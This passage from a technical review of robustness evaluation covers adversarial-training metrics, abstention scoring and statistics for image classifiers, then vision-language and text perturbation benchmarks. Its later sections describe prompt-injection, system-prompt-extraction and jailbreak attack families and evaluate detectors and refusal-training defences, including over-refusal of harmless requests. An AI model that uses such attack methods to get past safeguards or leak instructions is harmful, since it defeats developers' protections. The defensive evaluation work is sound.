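| A million generated images | Higher | Little change for L∞ and LPIPS, lower for L2, higher for the mixture |

The result for network size is surprising because larger networks usually do better against the attack they trained on. Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks overfit to the attack types seen in training. With L∞ training, the ResNet-101 had much higher clean accuracy than the smaller networks but a lower CR, so clean accuracy would have been a poor guide for choosing a network size.

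The networks differed in design as well as size, though. In the standard designs, the better networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, use one type of building block, and the worse ones, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, use another. All the networks were also trained for the same number of epochs, which may not suit the larger ones. Within the ConvNeXt family, UA2 on ImageNet-UA mostly rose with size, so the advantage of small networks is unlikely to be general.

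The Elastic attack accounts for much of the difference between the two scores when the number of training epochs varies. Longer LPIPS-limited training lowered worst-case CR against Elastic but improved it against most other attacks. Adding Elastic to the training attacks hardly changed this pattern. With L∞ training, worst-case CR fell quickly in the first 50 epochs because the network started with random guesses, which are right 10% of the time under any attack, and became easier to fool as it learned.

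With LPIPS-limited training, extra data made the network more robust to pixel and JPEG attacks but considerably less robust to StAdv and ReColor. Reporting only the average would have hidden this difference.

The extra-data network reached an average CR of 69.14, which Dai and colleagues call the best result so far, ahead of the leaderboard's 67.76. But they tested it with weaker Lp attacks to save time, and they state that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The 1.4-point lead may come from the weaker attacks. Comparisons within each controlled experiment are more reliable because every network took the same tests.

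### Scoring models that may decline to answer

Some defences let the model reject an image instead of classifying it. Ordinary accuracy counts every rejection as an error, but if only the classified images were scored, a model could do well by rejecting nearly everything. Stutz and colleagues developed a defence of this kind and a way to score it.

Their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, teaches a network to become less confident as an image moves away from the original. For a change δ and a limit ε, the network's target is a mixture of the correct label and an even spread over all K categories:

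$$\tilde y=\lambda\,\text{onehot}(y)+(1-\lambda)\frac1K,\qquad \lambda=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{10}.$$

The term onehot(y) puts all the probability on the correct category. With ten categories, the target probability for the correct one is 100% on the original image, about 41% at a tenth of the limit and 10% at the limit. Stutz and colleagues hoped the network would stay unconfident beyond the limit and under other attacks, so that it could reject those images too.

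They score a model in three steps.

1. On held-out clean images, set a confidence threshold τ that at least 99% of the correctly classified ones pass. The threshold never depends on attacked images, so the developer cannot tune it to the test.
2. Attack each test image by maximising the confidence of a wrong category, since an unconfident error would be rejected.
3. Calculate the error rate among images that can pass the threshold.

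In symbols, with c for the model's confidence, the last step is

$$\text{RErr}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_n\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\;c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau}\mathbf 1\{f(x_n+\delta)\ne y_n\}}{\sum_n\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf 1\{c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau\}}.$$

The denominator counts images with at least one allowed version that passes, and the unaltered image counts as an allowed version. The numerator counts images with at least one allowed version that passes and that the model misclassifies. If 90 of 100 images have a version that passes, and the attacker can get a confident wrong answer on 36 of those, the error is 36/90, or 40%.

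The table gives this error in percent for three CIFAR-10 networks, all trained against only L∞ attacks of size 0.03. The network trained with ordinary adversarial training used the same ResNet-20 and the same even mix of clean and attacked images, and it could also reject images. TRADES is a widely used variant of adversarial training.

| Test | Calibrated training | Ordinary adversarial training | TRADES |
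|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 6.7 | 15.5 | 13.2 |
| L∞, 0.03 (seen) | 68.4 | 62.7 | 43.5 |
| L∞, 0.06 | 92.4 | 93.7 | 81.0 |
| L2, 2 | 52.2 | 98.4 | 70.9 |
| L1, 24 | 58.8 | 98.4 | 96.9 |
| Altered border | 66.1 | 78.7 | 72.1 |
| Corruptions | 8.5 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Calibrated training is much more robust than TRADES to L2 and L1 attacks, but loses some robustness to L∞ attacks, the kind it trained on. The TRADES network has about 46 million weights, compared with 4.3 million for the calibrated one. This difference in size makes the TRADES network's lead under L∞ attacks hard to interpret, but makes the calibrated network's lead under L2 and L1 attacks more impressive.

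Thorough attacks matter even more for such defences. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the best single attack run gave the calibrated network an error of 23.6%. Taking the most damaging result for each image across 84 runs of seven attacks raised the error to 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, the error rose only from 52.1% to 56.0%. An evaluator who used only the best single run would therefore have overstated the calibrated network's advantage by more than 11 points.

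The score also counts every rejected attack as a success for the defence. That is reasonable if a person can check the rejected images, but not if a car has to act immediately or the attacker wants to stop the system from answering. A report should therefore include the share of attacked images that the model rejects, and the model's ordinary accuracy with every rejection counted as an error.

### Allowing for chance

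Even a well-matched comparison can give the wrong answer by chance, because the test uses a limited number of images. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 50% accuracy, the margin of error is 3.1 points with 1,000 images, 1.0 with 10,000 and 0.4 with 50,000. Stutz and colleagues measured errors under attack on 1,000 images, so chance could easily explain the difference between 92.4% and 93.7% in the table, but not the difference between 52.2% and 98.4%. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the 0.4-point difference between Meta Noise Generation and L∞ training on generated images is also too small to rank the two methods.

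Comparisons of many models need wider confidence intervals, because some of the intervals will miss the true value by chance. With 204 models, about ten 95% intervals would miss on a given test set. Taori and colleagues used 99.5% intervals, so only about one should miss.

#### Paired tests

A single model's margin of error is a crude guide to the difference between two models tested on the same images. Many images are easy for both models or hard for both, and these don't help determine which model is better. A paired test uses only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

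Suppose an old method gets 500 of 1,000 images right under attack and a new one gets 530. If only the new model is right on 50 images and only the old model is right on 20, the lead is 3.0 points with a margin of error of about 1.6, so it is probably real. If those counts are 250 and 220, the lead is still 3.0 points, but the margin of error is 4.2. The accuracies are the same in both cases, so evaluators need to save the result for every image to tell them apart. The testbed by Taori and colleagues saves about a billion such predictions.

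#### Attack seeds and training seeds

Attacks and training both start from random numbers, and repeating one doesn't measure the variation caused by the other. In the tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, changing the attack seed hardly affected UA2, so the measurement is very repeatable for a given trained network. This doesn't show that training the same network again would give a similar score.

The paper's own results suggest that it might not. Its three CIFAR-10 networks trained on L∞ attacks of size 8/255 have UA2 scores of 39.8, 41.4 and 41.5. The networks came from different training code, so the 1.7-point range reflects more than chance, but it does show how much baselines with the same name can differ.

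Developers need to repeat training several times before crediting a method with an improvement. If the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, three runs of each method give a 95% margin of about 1.1 points on the difference between their averages. The 1.2-point gain from perceptual adversarial training would only just exceed that margin, and developers can't estimate the margin from a single run of each method. Three runs, as in the controlled experiments by Dai and colleagues, are a sensible minimum when there is enough compute. Otherwise, developers could repeat the runs on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-100 to estimate the variation roughly.

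### Reporting checklist

1. Architecture, number of weights, and all training data, including generated images and pretraining.
2. Epochs, attack steps per image and total computing time for each method.
3. The number of settings tried for each method, including the baseline, and the rule for choosing among them.
4. The strongest baseline found anywhere in the paper, with its clean accuracy, used consistently in the text and tables.
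5. Clean accuracy and accuracy under each attack at several training sizes, so that readers can compare networks with equal clean accuracy.
6. For effective robustness, the ordinary models behind the trend, their training data, a plot of the fit, and relative robustness.
7. For models that may reject images, the threshold rule, the rejection rate on clean and attacked images, and results for baselines with the same option.
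8. The number of test images, the number of training runs and attack seeds, and a paired margin of error for the main comparison.
9. The result for each image under each attack.

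## Testing vision-language and language models

The benchmarks described so far test classifiers that choose from a fixed list of categories. A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer, while a language model takes only text. Developers usually train both on web data that outsiders cannot inspect, so evaluators have to report that they don't know which perturbations the model saw in training.

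| Decision | Image classifier | Model that takes text, or text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the perturbation | A norm on the pixels or settings | The same for pictures; for text, an edit limit or unchanged meaning |
| Score that shows the input was useless | Guessing | Accuracy with the picture removed |
| Cost of a defence | Lower clean accuracy | Harmless requests refused |
| Baselines | Standard training methods | The undefended model and a simple filter |
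| Reference score | ATA | No established equivalent |

### VLM-RobustBench

*VLM-RobustBench* alters the pictures in multiple-choice questions but not the text. It applies 42 corruptions at three severities, covering noise, blur, weather, compression, geometric distortion, occlusion, colour, resolution and additions such as watermarks. It also applies seven changes that have no severity levels: horizontal and vertical flips, greyscale, colour inversion, swapped colour channels and two automatic contrast adjustments. This gives 133 test conditions.

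The researchers tested eleven open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Their main results cover the nine that answered without reasoning in writing first. The questions come from MMBench, which mostly tests visual perception, and MMMU-Pro, which has professional-level questions with ten answer options.

Because most of the changes do little harm, a plain average would hide the few that do a lot. The benchmark therefore reports drops from clean accuracy in several ways:

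- The worst-case drop is the largest over all 133 conditions.
- The severe-failure rate is the share of conditions that cost a model more than a tenth of its clean accuracy.
- Two further measures cover low severity only: the largest drop, and the share of corruptions that cost at most one point.

The table gives accuracy in percent and the worst-case drop in points.

| Model | MMBench: clean | No picture | Worst drop | MMMU-Pro: clean | No picture | Worst drop |
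|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 40.2 | 26.3 | 31.5 | 24.4 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 42.0 | 30.2 | 35.2 | 23.8 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 43.0 | 29.4 | 40.7 | 23.7 | 14.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 41.4 | 30.5 | 37.3 | 25.0 | 11.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 38.3 | 31.7 | 41.0 | 26.8 | 12.3 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 42.1 | 29.4 | 42.0 | 26.9 | 9.6 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5 | 44.9 | 33.1 | 31.8 | 19.8 | 5.6 |
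| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 40.0 | 33.9 | 31.2 | 23.8 | 5.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3 | 41.2 | 32.1 | 33.0 | 22.2 | 9.9 |

On MMBench, between 64% and 90% of the low-severity corruptions lowered a model's score by at most one point, and severe-failure rates ranged from 3.8% to 9.8%. High-severity "upsample", which enlarges the picture sixfold, was the worst condition for every model. Strong elastic warping was second. The heaviest JPEG compression lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than a point on average. Across the nine models, scores fell 8.1 points under mild glass blur and 1.6 points under severe darkening.

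The researchers conclude that these models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suggest that warping and resampling disrupt the small patches that the models divide a picture into, but they did not test this explanation. Enlarging a picture does not by itself remove information, so part of the largest drop may come from how each model then shrinks or crops it.

Some of the changes can also alter the correct answer. Colour inversion lowered MMBench scores by 10.1 points and a vertical flip lowered them by 10.3, larger drops than 39 of the 42 corruptions caused at their highest severity. A flip changes the answer to a question about which object is on top, and inversion does the same for a question about colour, so a model that describes the altered picture correctly would lose marks on such questions. People would need to answer a sample of the questions using the altered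 pictures to establish how much of those drops comes from model errors.

The net drop in accuracy also understates how many answers a perturbation affects, because some answers change from wrong to right. On MMMU-Pro, the vertical flip turned 8.3% of answers from right to wrong and 4.1% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 4.2 points although about one answer in eight changed between right and wrong.

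### Accuracy with the picture removed

A model can often answer a question about a picture without the picture, because the wording makes some options more likely. Accuracy on corrupted pictures is therefore hard to interpret without a no-image baseline, which is the accuracy on the same questions with the pictures removed.

Gemma 3's results show why a model should also be tested without pictures. On MMMU-Pro, it answers 22.2% of the questions correctly with no picture, 33.0% with clean pictures and 23.1% with pictures enlarged sixfold. Clean pictures add 10.8 points and enlarged ones only 0.9, so the enlargement removes about 92% of the pictures' benefit, even though the model seems to keep 70% of its ability when only the two scores with pictures are compared. On MMBench, the same enlargement lowers accuracy by 32.1 points, more than three times as much, but this is a smaller share of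 the benefit, about 73%, because clean pictures add 44.1 points there.

*VLM-RobustBench* calls the contribution of clean pictures the visual gain and this share the relative corruption error:

$$\text{RCE}=100\times\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{no image}}}.$$

An RCE of 100% means that the model does as well with the altered picture as with no picture, and a higher value means that it does worse with the altered picture. The visual gain averages 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so even a small drop on MMMU-Pro can remove most of a model's visual gain.

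The ratio becomes unreliable when the visual gain is small. The paper reports an MMMU-Pro sample of 532 questions, but no whole number of correct answers out of 532 gives 31.5% or 40.7%. All nine clean accuracies fit a sample of 324. If the sample was 324, pictures help Qwen3-VL-4B answer a net 23 more questions correctly, and each of its two most harmful conditions costs it 24. Its RCE under those conditions is therefore 104%, which the researchers describe as "truly adversarial", but a difference of one question puts it above 100%. The same model's average RCE is −6.8%, which corresponds to an accuracy gain of about half a percentage point under corruption.

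Removing the picture also creates an unusual input. A response that only requests the missing picture scores zero, which makes the no-picture baseline too low. Evaluators can check for this by substituting a blank picture or one from another question.

Written reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy but not its robustness. The "thinking" version scored 50.0% on clean MMMU-Pro questions, compared with 35.2% for the version that answered directly, but its worst-case drop was 23.1 points instead of 9.0. The thinking version presumably made better use of the images, so more of its accuracy depended on them. Without a no-image baseline for that version, nobody can tell whether it lost a larger share of the accuracy it gained from the images.

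### What replaces a norm for text

A pixel value can change by one step out of 255, but words have no equivalent small change. Changing one letter turns "now" into "not", while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. The number of edits is therefore a poor measure of whether the correct answer is still the same, so evaluators need to check the meaning separately.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) perturbs the questions in existing language-model tests. It limits most edits by number or probability. For example, each word has a 50% chance of receiving typos and a 30% chance of being selected for splitting or merging. Padding adds five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks to each end of the prompt. Other changes add a persona or an emotional phrase. Paraphrases have no edit limit but must keep the meaning.

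They define a change as preserving meaning if the expected answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. They checked the four riskiest changes: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. For each combination of test and change, three experts labelled 35 examples and GPT-5 judged 100. GPT-5 found five failures in its 2,400 examples, a preservation rate of 99.8%. One failure came from splitting a phrase like "greater than", which can change the logic of a question.

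GPT-5 marked 0.2% of the examples as failures, but the true share may be higher. GPT-5 and the experts disagreed on 6% of the examples they both labelled. If the experts saw damage in most of those cases, several percent of the altered questions have no reliable answer, and some of the measured drops are no larger than that.

### How much harmless rewording costs

Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. The table gives results for five of them on six multiple-choice tests. For each kind of change, it shows the drop in points under the most harmful change, averaged over the tests.

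| Model | Typos, spacing and other word changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Changes inside words hurt every model by a similar amount, whereas padding mostly hurts the open-weight ones. Paraphrasing seems to do little harm to any model except GPT-5, but GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and text from a language model may be tidier and easier than the original question. All the figures are biased upward because each is the worst result from several changes, which partly reflects chance.

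A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Models with similar scores can also swap places by chance, so this figure should be compared with how often the ranking changes on a fresh sample of unaltered questions.

The benchmark also separates difficulty from sensitivity to wording. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D is the question and P is the version of the prompt, then

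$$\text{Var}(Y)=\text{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big].$$

The first term is large when some questions are always easy and others always hard. The second is large when the model answers some versions of a question correctly and others incorrectly. The brittleness score is the second term's share of the total. For example, if a model correctly answers every version of one question and half the versions of another, the terms are 0.0625 and 0.125, so brittleness is 67%.

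Wording accounts for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. But a model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly in every version, and the remaining question correctly in half of its versions, also has a brittleness of 50%, even though its accuracy is 99.5%. Brittleness describes where a model's inconsistency comes from, and the drop in accuracy is a better guide to how much harm that inconsistency does. Each version ran only once, so the second term includes any randomness in the model's answers.

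Results from different text benchmarks are rarely directly comparable because researchers write their own code for perturbations such as "typos" or "extra spaces". *perturber* (2026) addresses this with a shared set of 68 precisely defined text changes in 11 families.

### Leaving out one family of attacks

Some people write prompts to make a model break its rules or reveal confidential instructions. One defence is a detector that flags such prompts before the model answers. To find out whether a detector works on new kinds of attack, an evaluator can leave one family of attacks out of its training data, test it on that family, and repeat this for each family.

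1. Sort the known attacks into families according to how they work.
2. Remove one family from training, tuning and the choice of alarm threshold.
3. Train the detector on the remaining families and on harmless prompts.
4. Test it on the missing family and on new harmless prompts.
5. Repeat for each family, and report every result as well as the average.

The main measures are recall (the share of attacks the detector flags) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless prompts it flags).

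Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, report that their detector, AdvGuard, had a mean recall of 99.98% on attack families held out of training. AdvGuard protects the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. It scores each query by itself and links it to the most similar earlier query in the session. A small neural network then classifies the resulting groups of linked queries. The researchers held out each of four attack families in turn, and recall was 100% for three and 99.90% for the fourth, with no false positives. Each fold had about 2,000 test groups, half of them attacks, so the detector missed roughly one attack group in 4,000.

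The four families produce queries by paraphrasing, optimisation, a trained attacking agent or random mutation. However, the experiments use all of them to extract the system prompt, and all of them produce many related queries. The network receives only the similarity between queries and the arrangement of the links between them, not their text, so methods that look different to a person may give it almost identical inputs. The test therefore resembles holding out one type of blur while training on several others. It provides good evidence about new ways of generating the same pattern, but little about attacks that leave a different one.

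The held-out test also seems easier than normal use. When Nayan and colleagues mixed attacks into streams of harmless queries, recall ranged from 91.1% to 100% and the false positive rate reached 3.4%. A detector should not do better on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones, so the difference probably comes from the test conditions. The streams contained one attack for every nine harmless queries. If only one query in a thousand were an attack, a false positive rate of 3.4% would produce about 34 false alarms for each real attack.

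Nayan and colleagues partly tested AdvGuard against adaptive attackers by running two of the attack methods directly against the defended model, so that each new query could depend on earlier replies and refusals. Attackers recovered the exact system prompt in at most 1% of cases, compared with 73% to 95% without a defence. However, both methods predate AdvGuard and do not try to avoid the pattern it looks for. The researchers argue that hiding the pattern would make extraction less efficient, but they did not test attacks that do so. By the standard of adaptive evaluation for image defences, that would be the main experiment.

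The study includes useful baselines. A simple filter that removes leaked text from the replies allowed exact recovery in up to 19% of cases. PromptKeeper, an existing defence that checks the replies for leaks, allowed slightly less partial leakage than AdvGuard in seven of eight comparisons. Unlike AdvGuard, it needs access to the system prompt and the replies.

### When the held-out attacks look different

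Other detectors do much worse on held-out attacks. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), two methods whose thresholds came from the other families had average F1 scores of only 0.45 to 0.51. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and has a maximum of 1.)

Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, trained the same detector on two splits of one dataset. It was 100% accurate on a random split. On the other split, where 60% of the attacks in the test set belonged to three types missing from training, accuracy fell to 75.5%. A rule that calls every prompt malicious would be 66.0% accurate on that test set and have a slightly higher F1 than the detector (79.5% against 77.9%).

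The withheld types were instructions hidden by encoding them, splitting them up or writing them in another language. The detector still caught 88% of the split instructions but only 18% of the encoded ones, a gap that a single average over the withheld types would have hidden.

Adding 24 examples of the encoded and split types to the training data raised accuracy on a related test from 66.7% to 96.5%. Akhi then wrote new encoded prompts, half of them harmless. The table gives the percentage that each detector classified correctly. ProtectAI v2 is a published detector that had not been trained on this dataset.

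| Encoded prompts | Original detector | With 24 examples | ProtectAI v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 23.3 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Harmless | 92.0 | 9.3 | 12.0 |

Training on the extra examples had made the detector flag nearly anything encoded. ProtectAI v2 does much the same. Its accuracy on the main test, 93.6%, was the highest of any detector there, in large part because that test has no harmless encoded prompts. Evaluators need harmless prompts that resemble each held-out family. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) and *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) both include harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks.

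A test can also be less varied than its number of families suggests. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses twelve families, but three of them apply the same paraphrasing method with different text generators. In another family, every prompt contained the same underlying request, so the researchers built a replacement with 850 different requests.

### Comparing training methods by what they refuse

Developers can also change the model so that it refuses malicious requests. Clean accuracy does not measure how much this reduces the model's usefulness, because a model can keep its knowledge and still refuse to use it. The closest equivalent to clean accuracy here is the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests, including ones that only sound dangerous.

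In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared five methods on five language models. Each method was trained on 15 harmless prompts and 15 harmful ones, which came from three attack types. The test covered nine attack types, six of which were not in the training prompts. The table gives averages over the five models, in percent.

| Method | Attacks refused | Ordinary requests answered | Harmless but alarming requests refused |
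|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.2 | 99.1 | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 96.1 | 24.6 | 81.6 |
| Fine-tuning small added matrices (LoRA) | 95.6 | 67.6 | 32.7 |
| ASGuard (rescales chosen attention heads) | 79.5 | 97.8 | 11.7 |
| DDPO (adds a learned vector at one layer) | 96.0 | 91.2 | 12.2 |
| AttentionSwitch (chooses and rescales heads together) | 96.6 | 97.7 | 10.1 |

Four of the methods refuse attacks at rates within a point of one another. Full fine-tuning reaches its rate by refusing most requests of every kind. It is also a poor baseline, because four of the five fine-tuned models scored about 24% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question. That is no better than guessing, so the training had damaged the models, and gentler settings might have produced a much stronger baseline. DDPO is the more meaningful comparison, and AttentionSwitch's main advantage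 over it is that it answers more ordinary requests.

The refusal rate gives equal weight to nine attack types, three seen in training and six unseen, so AttentionSwitch must have refused at least 94.9% of the unseen attacks on average, even if it refused every seen one. But five of the six unseen types use the model's gradients to search for effective strings of text, as one of the training types does. Only the sixth, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, clearly belongs to a different family.

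A separate experiment gives better evidence on that family. Obidov and colleagues trained the defences on plain harmful requests, with no attacks, and let the rewriting attack respond to each defended model. AttentionSwitch kept its advantage, though nearly one attempt in five against it still succeeded. It refused 81.5% of attempts on average, compared with 73.6% for DDPO and 48.9% for the undefended models.

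None of these defence studies has an equivalent of ATA. Without one, a recall of 80% on a held-out family could mean that the defence generalises badly, or that the family is hard to detect even after training on it. Akhi's experiment with added examples comes closest, since it tests one detector before and after exposure to the same attack types. But the exposure also changed how many harmless prompts the detector flagged, and attack families can't be matched by strength because prompts have no shared scale for it.

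Evaluators could build a reference by training the same defence on each attack family and setting every version's threshold to flag the same share of harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as 1%. The number of queries allowed to the attacker could replace distortion size. A detector that caught 60% of a family when it was held out and 90% after training on it would score 67 (60/90 as a percentage). For vision-language models, fine-tuning on each corruption would provide a similar upper reference, and accuracy without the image would provide the lower one.
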